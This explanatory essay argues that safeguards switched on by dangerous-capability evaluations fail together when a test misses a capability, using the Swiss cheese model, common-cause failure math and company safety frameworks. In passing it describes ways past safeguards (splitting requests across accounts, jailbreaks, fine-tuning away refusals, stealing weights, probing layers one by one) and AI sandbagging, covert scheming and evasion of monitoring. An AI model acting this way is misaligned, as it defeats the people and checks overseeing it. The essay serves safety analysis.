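# Correlated failure between capability evaluations and other layers of AI protection

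## Capability evaluations as one layer of protection among several

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models typically run these tests before release, and many repeat them during training and afterwards. They also use other protections: they train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen what users type and what the model writes back, limit who gets access, and guard the model's files against theft. Developers and outside researchers mostly agree that the tests miss things. Companies often use the test results to choose how strong the other protections should be, which weakens the common argument that those protections will catch whatever the tests miss.

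### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, made an early case for dangerous capability evaluations. These test what a model is able to do, which the paper separates from what it is inclined to do. Because a malicious user can supply the intention, the paper recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm when someone misuses it or when the model itself has harmful goals. It lists nine abilities to test for, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of a controlled environment and paying for computing power elsewhere. ARC Evals, a nonprofit team that later became METR, had already checked GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release,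 and OpenAI had tested GPT-4's skill at hacking and at buying certain chemical compounds.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools, extra training or more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to write out its reasoning could raise its performance significantly. When an evaluation fails to reveal a dangerous ability, the result is a missed capability, or false negative. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging.

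Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model completes a step in a cyberattack, evaluators know it can do that step, but if it fails, it might have succeeded with a better prompt or another month of work on its tools.

To act on evaluation scores, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say a model needs stronger protection. For instance, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Developers set out their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements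 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which used capability thresholds.

### The safeguards a harmful request would meet

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has catalogued the safeguards that its members use or study. If somebody asked a model for help in making a virus spread more easily, these safeguards would apply roughly as follows.

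Access limits come first. The developer may require proof of identity, and may reserve the least restricted version of a model for people whose work it has checked, such as vaccine researchers. A request from an approved account then goes to an input classifier, a program (often a language model) that identifies forbidden text and can block it. A user can get past some classifiers by breaking the request into harmless-looking steps or spreading the steps over several accounts.

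A request that gets through reaches the model. The model may be unable to answer because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Otherwise the developer relies on refusal training, which teaches the model to decline such requests. Users get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that rephrase or disguise what they want. Anyone able to train the model further can sometimes undo the refusal training with a few dozen examples. An output classifier then checks whatever the model writes and can cut an answer off halfway.

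Monitoring works more slowly. Software and staff search stored conversations for patterns that no single message reveals. The company can then close an account or, in severe cases, contact the police. There are further obstacles to misuse outside the company, such as screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Security is separate from this sequence because several of the other layers depend on it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's access limits, classifiers and monitoring no longer apply.

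None of these measures is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

A model's baseline safeguards, which might include ordinary refusal training, are in place whatever its evaluations show. A developer switches on or strengthens an evaluation-gated safeguard only when an evaluation indicates that the model has reached a threshold or may have. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. The companies deserve some credit for acting on inconclusive results rather than waiting for proof. But if the tests had wrongly ruled out that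 risk, the companies would not have had this reason to add the safeguards.

### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defense in depth means using several protective layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. OpenAI lists it among its principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects that solving AI safety will take defense in depth, which he also calls the "Swiss cheese" approach, rather than a single brilliant idea.

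The Swiss cheese model comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied accidents in complex systems. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examined disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Each happened only because several causes combined. Reason pictured an organization as a row of planes, one behind the other, with senior decision makers at one end and physical defenses at the other.

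Ten years later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented the defenses as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, and each hole is a weakness in it. The holes open, close and move, and harm usually follows only when holes in many slices "momentarily line up". *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health agency AHRQ, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices that guard against it might include a convention for identifying left and right on scans, a rule about marking the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a second check of the records and the mark in the operating room.

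Reason gave two explanations for the holes. Active failures are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures build into a system. They can lie dormant for years, and they can leave "longlasting holes" in the defenses, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. Reason thought latent conditions mattered more than the public attention to operators suggested. He cited an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them, and most came from maintenance or from decisions higher up. In the 1990 paper, Reason also warned that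 elaborate defenses in depth make a system opaque to the people who run it.

People often use the Swiss cheese model loosely. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 health care quality professionals who said they knew the model well. Only about three in ten recognized that an active error is one of the holes, and a similar share chose adding a slice as a way to make the system safer. Perneger also found that earlier versions of the drawing showed what caused the weaknesses, while the 2000 version, with the familiar slices, left those causal pathways out. A reader who knows only the slices can easily conclude that holes appear at random and independently in each slice.

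### The argument from the remaining layers

Applied to evaluations, the argument from defense in depth needs four premises:

1. Evaluations miss some dangerous capabilities.
2. When they do, other layers of protection remain.
3. Those layers are strong enough to prevent the harm.
4. Those layers do not fail for the same reason as the evaluation.

If all four hold, a missed capability is a tolerable fault, like a single hole in a single slice.

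Almost everyone, including the people who recommend evaluations, accepts that they miss things. Shevlane and colleagues called model evaluation necessary but "not sufficient", and worried that companies would release risky models "under a false sense of security". Barnett and Thiergart value evaluations but would not make them the main way of ensuring safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is more critical. It examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, in which Google DeepMind relied on test results to argue that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to scheme against its overseers. The reviewers built a counter-case, objecting that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging and that experience in safety-critical industries counts against basing a high-stakes deployment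 decision on behavioral tests alone.

Capability evaluations are worth keeping because, without them, a developer would have to guess which models need heavy protection or give it to all of them. The Frontier Model Forum defends testing first because it lets developers scale their safety measures to what a model can do. In 2026, when OpenAI described how it had rebuilt the safeguards for its long-running models around defense in depth, it claimed only that evaluations can give "a sense" of whether a system is safe to deploy. That modest claim seems about right, and the criticism above doesn't require anyone to stop testing.

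It is also easy to accept that other layers remain, at least where a model has baseline safeguards. Evidence is needed to show whether they are strong enough, and the answer will differ by layer and attacker.

The premise about shared causes is the hard one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm across seven ways the techniques can fail. It gives the extreme case, in which every technique has exactly the same failure modes and stacking them would add no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail because of one shared cause, such as a flood that disables both a power plant's pumps and its backup generators. Multiplying several small failure rates together to get a tiny one assumes that the layers have no such shared causes.

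### Layers that block and a layer that informs

A classifier and an evaluation can both appear on a list of safety measures, but they do different jobs. A working classifier stops dangerous text from reaching the user. An evaluation may have been finished months before anyone makes a dangerous request, and it protects people only through the decisions that followed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats evaluation this way, as evidence "for decisions and safeguards" that cannot ensure safety if the people in charge disregard it. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same order in company practice, with developers assessing capabilities first and then applying the appropriate mitigations to a model that crosses a threshold.

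Bengio and colleagues' Swiss cheese diagram for AI has four slices: measures in training, measures in deployment, monitoring after release, and the resilience of society. It does not include evaluation as a slice, which seems correct. Like Reason's 2000 drawing, the diagram does not show how earlier decisions lead to holes in the slices. In AI development, for example, a test result affects how strong several of the slices are.

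A worrying evaluation result can lead a company to hold a model back, which blocks more harm than any filter. But if the evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the company has no such result to act on, and it releases the model with the same protection it gives models it believes are harmless.

A missed capability therefore resembles Reason's latent conditions more than an active failure. It arises before any misuse, among people far removed from it, and can lie dormant until someone discovers what the model can do. Reason noted that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be. Similarly, a developer that faithfully follows its own policy after a falsely reassuring test can still leave gaps in several safeguards. Because the same judgment produced these gaps, they can line up without coincidence.

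Fire protection in a building can have the same structure. Suppose a town requires a smoke alarm and two extinguishers in every building, and bases all other protections on an inspector's hazard rating. A building with a low rating needs four sprinklers, while one with a high rating needs forty, along with fire doors and an alarm line to the fire station. The inspector overlooks drums of solvent behind a locked basement door and rates the building low. When the solvent catches fire, the building burns down even though all four sprinklers work as designed.

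The inspector's one oversight weakened or removed the inspection, the sprinklers, and the rules on doors and alarm lines, which the owner might have counted as separate protections before the fire. The baseline protections, the smoke alarm and the extinguishers, were still on the wall because they did not depend on the rating. If the town had required forty sprinklers everywhere, the same oversight would have done much less damage, but every quiet office would have paid for plumbing it was unlikely to need.

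## The chance that every layer fails

Two protective layers fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other has. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. If each fails one time in a hundred, both will fail one time in ten thousand.

This product rule makes mediocre layers look very good in combination. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.0000000001, a hundred million times lower than for the single technique. If the ten always fail together, the chance stays at 10 percent, and the single technique is the better choice. Most real protections fall between these extremes.

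### Failures with a common cause

Engineers often describe the middle ground with the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that strike it alone and those that come from a common-cause event, which disables every component in the group at once. The beta factor, written β, is the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from common-cause events, as *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines it. For two layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

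P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, common-cause events contribute 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Independent failures that coincide contribute (0.9 × 0.01)², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives, even though 90% of each layer's failures are independent of the other layer.

More layers of the same kind barely help. A third layer would lower the figure from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and a hundred more would not lower it below 0.001, because the common cause disables them all.

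The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says a higher chance of common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency at a plant. When its analysts assess a faulty component, they adjust the probability that it fails and the probability that its redundant counterparts fail with it. An NRC handbook on risk assessment lists the beta-factor model and two more detailed ones, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which allow for events that disable only some of the components in a group.

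The beta factor suits a row of similar pumps, which a flood would stop all at once, better than it suits AI safeguards. A capability that evaluations miss doesn't stop a classifier from working, but it can lead the developer to run a weaker classifier, or none. The calculation therefore has to allow for layers that get worse without failing completely.

### A stack that depends on a test

Suppose a model really has a dangerous capability, and somebody makes one attempt to use it for harm. Three numbers then matter:

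- m is the chance that the evaluation missed the capability.
- S is the chance that the attempt gets through the strong stack, meaning all the safeguards the developer uses once it knows about the capability.
- W is the chance that the attempt gets through the baseline stack, meaning the safeguards the model gets anyway.

With probability 1 − m, the evaluation found the capability and the attempt meets the strong stack. With probability m, the evaluation missed it and the attempt meets the baseline stack. Only one of these can be true of a given model, so their contributions add:

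P(harm) = (1 − m) × S + m × W

For example, suppose m is 0.1 and each stack has three layers that fail independently of one another. Each layer lets an attempt through with probability 0.1 when strong and 0.5 at baseline. Then S = 0.1³ = 0.001 and W = 0.5³ = 0.125, so the chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0134.

These inputs are illustrative round numbers that make the sums easy to follow. They are not estimates for any company's models.

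If the developer had kept the strong stack on whatever the evaluation found, the chance of harm would have been 0.001, about a thirteenth as much. When the evaluation misses the capability, the developer doesn't switch on the three strong layers. A more tempting mistake is to multiply the evaluation's miss rate by the leak through those layers, as if the evaluation were a fourth layer. That gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of 134.

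About 93 percent of the risk (0.0125 out of 0.0134) comes from the missed branch, although only one capable model in ten falls into it. Making the strong layers perfect would remove only the other 7 percent. The evaluation is still well worth running in this example, because a developer that ran no tests and gave every model the baseline stack would face a 0.125 chance of harm, about nine times higher.

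The chance that a model that passed its tests is dangerous is not m, because it also depends on how common the capability is. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models have the capability, and that the tests never flag a model without it. The tests miss 20 of the 200, so 820 models pass, and about 2.4 percent of those have the capability. A misuse attempt on a randomly chosen model that passed would succeed with probability 0.024 × 0.125, or about 0.003. For a model that the tests had flagged as dangerous, the probability is 0.001, so on these numbers a misuse attempt is about three times as likely to succeed on a model that passed.

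The formula holds even if the layers within each stack are not independent, provided that S and W describe the whole stack. Only the step from 0.1 to 0.001 assumes independence, and real layers may not be independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of dangerous actions, and 5.2 percent of dangerous actions got past both. If the judges' misses were independent, the expected figure would be 1.1 percent.

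### Independent layers that still fail together

In the worked example, the three layers are independent once we know what the evaluation found, which statisticians call conditional independence. Someone who doesn't know the result will see the layers fail together much more often than independent layers would.

Following 1,000 attempts, each on a different model that has the capability, makes the reason visible:

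| | Capability found | Capability missed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Past the first layer | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Past the second layer | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Past the third layer | 0.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 |

The three layers are equally good, but the first lets through 14 percent of the attempts that reach it, the second 24 percent (34 of 140) and the third 39 percent (13.4 of 34). The first layer stops most attempts on well-protected models, so the attempts that get past it come disproportionately from models whose capability the evaluation missed. The second layer is weak on those models for the same reason.

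Each layer has an overall leak rate of 0.14 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5). Multiplying the three layers' rates together gives 0.0027, about a fifth of the true 0.0134. A developer could therefore audit every layer separately, measure each leak rate correctly, and still badly underestimate the chance that all three fail. To avoid this, it would have to test the layers together or measure how each one performs on a model whose evaluation was wrong.

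### The same problem in software

Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s with a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without talking to one another, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that if some inputs are harder than others, even teams that never communicate will tend to write programs that fail on the same ones. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of all programmers whose program would get it wrong. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically every input.

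They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25 percent of tosses. Both actually land tails in 26 percent (the average of 0.4² and 0.6²), although neither coin affects the other.

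One percentage point matters more when failures are rare. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a single version failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would cut that rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With a modest spread in difficulty across inputs, the same vote cut it by a factor of about 100, and getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions instead of the five needed under independence.

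Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, apply the result to a simpler system that is closer to a stack of AI safeguards. Two programs watch a plant, and either one can shut it down, so an accident requires both to fail. The chance that both fail equals the product-rule answer plus the variance of the difficulty, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one input to the next:

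P(both fail) = (average failure chance)² + variance

A variance cannot be negative, so the product rule never overstates the chance of joint failure in this model and nearly always understates it. In the paper's small invented example, one program fails with probability 0.0058. The product rule puts the chance that two programs both fail at 0.0000336. The true chance is 0.0037, about 110 times larger, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the risk.

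The gated stack has the same structure, but the evaluation result takes the place of the hard input. Each layer's leak rate is 0.1 or 0.5, depending on that result, with an average of 0.14 and a variance of 0.0144. For two layers the formula gives 0.14² + 0.0144 = 0.034, which matches the 34 attempts per thousand that got past the second layer in the table.

Experiments with real programs supported the theory. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program from programmers at two universities and ran them on a million test cases. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the versions failed simultaneously significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues note that redundancy still helped, since groups of three voting versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though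 some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) considers teams that have to use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. Its formula replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance can be negative if each version is strong where the other is weak, and the two would then, in theory, fail together less often than independent versions. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in a real application, and conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between versions.

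Evaluation gating pushes the covariance the other way. For two layers A and B, with leaks s when strong and w at baseline, it is

covariance = m × (1 − m) × (w_A − s_A) × (w_B − s_B)

This is positive whenever a worrying test result leads the developer to strengthen both layers, which is the purpose of gating them. It is zero if the result doesn't affect at least one of the layers. It would be negative only if a developer strengthened one layer because a test came back clean, which would be a strange policy.

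Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these equations to computer security. To find the chance that two intrusion detectors on one network both miss an attack, they sorted attacks into types, multiplied the detectors' miss rates for each type, weighted each product by how common the type was, and summed the results. The gated formula is the same kind of sum, with "capability found" and "capability missed" as its two types. Littlewood and Strigini also described an ideal for defense in depth, in which each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. An evaluation-gated safeguard does the reverse, since it is weakest when the evaluation has failed.

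### Attackers who keep trying

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the right tool for reasoning about attacks, because the defender doesn't know when the next successful attack will come or what form it will take. They are replying to some security specialists who object to putting probabilities on attacks because attackers act deliberately. Their argument seems right to me, but deliberate attackers do change the calculation.

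The worked example covers a single attempt. A developer may evaluate a model only a few times, while attackers can try again as often as the developer lets them. If every attempt has a fresh and independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through a stack with leak S is 1 − (1 − S)ⁿ. With the same inputs as before:

| Attempts | Strong stack | Baseline stack | Overall | Share from missed branch |
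|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.013 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.737 | 0.083 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.095 | over 0.999 | 0.186 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | over 0.999 | 0.669 | 15% |

An attacker who makes ten attempts on the baseline stack has about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes a hundred almost always succeeds. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting through the strong stack, and by a thousand attempts most of the risk comes from models whose capability the evaluation found. The 93 percent figure therefore applies only to a single attempt, and the strong stack's own failures matter more when an attacker keeps trying.

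That comparison assumes the same number of attempts in both cases, which may unfairly favor the baseline stack. A strong stack might include monitoring that closes suspicious accounts. If this monitoring stops an attacker after ten attempts while the baseline stack allows a hundred, the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.109, and 92 percent of that again comes from the missed branch.

Attackers also learn from their failures. It takes 1,000 attempts on average to get one request past three strong layers by luck. But an attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can find a trick for each layer separately and then combine them, which takes about ten attempts per layer, or thirty in all. Against the baseline stack, the same approach cuts the average from eight attempts to about six. The strong stack then takes only about five times as many attempts as the baseline, instead of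 125 times as many. The attacker can also reuse a combination that works, so later attempts aren't independent of earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until somebody fixes it.

The extra work a layer creates for an attacker depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the thirteen root servers of the internet's naming system. If an attacker must guess a separate password for each server, attacking all thirteen takes thirteen times as much work as attacking one. If all of them share a software defect that opens a back door, the twelve servers after the first add almost no work. If corrupting one server can subvert the whole set, each additional server gives the attacker another target.

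An attacker will also look for a way around the layers, such as stealing the model's weights. Suppose the theft has a 0.01 chance of succeeding. The chance of getting past the strong stack then rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. Nearly all of that comes from the theft, so better classifiers would hardly change it.

For these reasons, average leak rates are a poor guide to how often a capable adversary would succeed. Yang measured how often AI judges and a rule-based filter missed dangerous actions in fixed collections of cases, and warned that the results offer no assurance against someone who targets the cases every layer misses. Even without an attacker, the filter's miss rate rose from about 6 percent to 53 percent on an unfamiliar set of cases.

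Attackers can also choose among models. Suppose ten developers each have a model with the capability, and each evaluation has an independent 10 percent chance of missing it. There is then a 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten models is running on baseline safeguards. An attacker who makes one attempt on each model has a 12.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 8.3 percent for ten attempts on a single model, because success depends less on one developer's evaluation having failed.

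## How company safety frameworks tie safeguards to evaluation results

Each of the leading developers has a written procedure that determines whether a dangerous model gets strong safeguards or only the baseline ones. Someone decides that the model needs testing, testers try to bring out its abilities, a few senior people read the results, and the company applies the protection its framework prescribes for their finding. Most of the strong safeguards are applied only if this procedure calls for them.

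The frameworks have been changing. OpenAI still appeared to be using version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in early December 2026, although Axios reported in August that a rewrite was under way (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic replaced most of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and lists version 3.4, effective July 8, as current (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

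### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks model capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

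OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. These deployments include every frontier model it plans to release, internal agents that are a substantial advance, and older models whose conditions of use change, for instance because customers can now train them further. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether to test.

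A footnote makes an exception for models that OpenAI creates by fine-tuning or compressing a model it has already judged to be below High, or by training a smaller model to imitate it. These models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think their capability has risen significantly. The exception saves a lot of repetitive testing, but it also allows a capability missed in the original model to pass to the new ones without another check.

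In its tests, OpenAI tries to approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, the testers would also fine-tune the model. Much as Barnett and Thiergart do, the company treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It commits to allowing for this uncertainty but does not specify how large the allowance should be.

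Every covered model goes through automated tests that OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI also uses deep dives, such as laboratory studies, red-teaming by human experts and work by outside evaluators, to check whether the automated results are correct. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence.

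Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the group. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold by weighing all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, and not only the scores. But it can only recommend. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

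A finding that the model has crossed a threshold brings these requirements:

| Finding | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|
| High in biology and chemistry | High-standard security, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before external release |
| High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
| High in self-improvement | High-standard security |
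| Critical in any area | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards work. To show that its safeguards work against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

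AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, thought this version was clearer than the first about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But it also objected, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That objection concerns how strong the safeguards are once an evaluation triggers them. A missed capability causes a different problem, because then nobody writes a Safeguards Report at all.

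If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend "no further action". The model still has baseline safeguards, such as training to refuse help with building weapons. OpenAI also notes that safeguards from earlier releases can often be reused, so a model below the thresholds may have more protection than the framework requires. But OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Up to that point, the company's confidence in these areas came from its evaluation results.

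OpenAI's framework covers uncertain results in less detail than clear ones. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and the group can order a deep dive. The framework has no general rule that unresolved doubt counts as a crossing. OpenAI has still acted on doubts. Most recently, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical.

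### Anthropic's earlier rule

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic worked under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 as the ordinary standard and ASL-3 as the next one up. When a new model was notably more capable than the last fully assessed model, staff tested it against the capability thresholds, using versions without the safety training that might hide an ability. The model could keep the ASL-2 standard if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided that it was far enough below the thresholds.

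If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This assigned the burden of proof better than OpenAI's text does, because an inconclusive result led to more protection. However, a clear result that wrongly placed the model below the threshold still led to less protection.

The model would then have gone without many safeguards. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the ASL-3 deployment safeguards it was planning in October 2024 as four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic designed each layer to catch misuse that got past the ones before it. The security plan was also long, and included requiring several people to approve any access to the model weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

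These measures work in very different ways, but they are not fully separate protections, because the obligation to adopt them all came from a finding that a model had reached a threshold or might have. Without that finding, Anthropic could have run a capable model with none of the four deployment layers at ASL-3 strength without violating its own policy. Security depended less on the finding, since many of the planned controls were already in place.

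The rule also required Anthropic to know how far a model was from a threshold, which was hard to measure. The first version of the policy, from 2023, called for a buffer so that tests would give warning before a model trained at six times the scale could reach the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of many answers.

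Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which was probably right for the models of 2024. By early 2026 the problem was more serious. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covered the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than the company would like.

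Under Anthropic's policy, only a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed a written case that the company had dealt with the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway. It had promised these reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely only on its judgment about whether a model had crossed the threshold. In this one respect, the scrutiny a model received no longer depended on an evaluation result.

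### The move to overall risk reports

Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, followed two weeks later, on February 24, 2026. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of detailed safety goals, along with Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Under the old rule, Anthropic mainly assessed whether a particular model had crossed a threshold, while the Risk Reports consider the models' capabilities, behavioral tendencies and safeguards together.

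Thresholds remain part of the policy. In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI research means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. In May, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Some measures evidently still take effect only when triggered, since the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's short Swedish news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

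Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the newer approach. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings relies on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Two others are that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers more plausible.

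This kind of argument can still hold if testers miss a capability. If a model turned out to be much better at acting covertly than its testers believed, the risk might still be low because the model had no inclination to do harm. But some of the claims depend on one another. A model that can hide what it is doing can probably also evade monitoring, so underestimating its covert abilities would also weaken the claim about monitoring. Anthropic lists as limitations of its analysis that models may be better at acting covertly than it thinks and may recognize tests more often.

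The reports can also include evidence from outside capability tests. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) notes that the August report raised one risk level, which covers hazards such as models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Under a threshold-based policy, such incidents might have changed nothing unless they also showed that a model had crossed a threshold.

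In return, Anthropic accepted a less binding policy. Under version 2, crossing a threshold obliged the company to upgrade its safeguards, whereas a change from "very low" to "low" does not by itself oblige it to activate any. The April update helpfully clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it, but outsiders can rely less on that freedom than they could on a duty to pause.

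### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one, and its early warning evaluations are meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. After an alert, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

For abilities that people could misuse, the response includes developing safeguards and writing a safety case. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The framework also recommends a security level for each critical capability. A model that doesn't trigger an alert can proceed with Google's ordinary protections, and testing continues.

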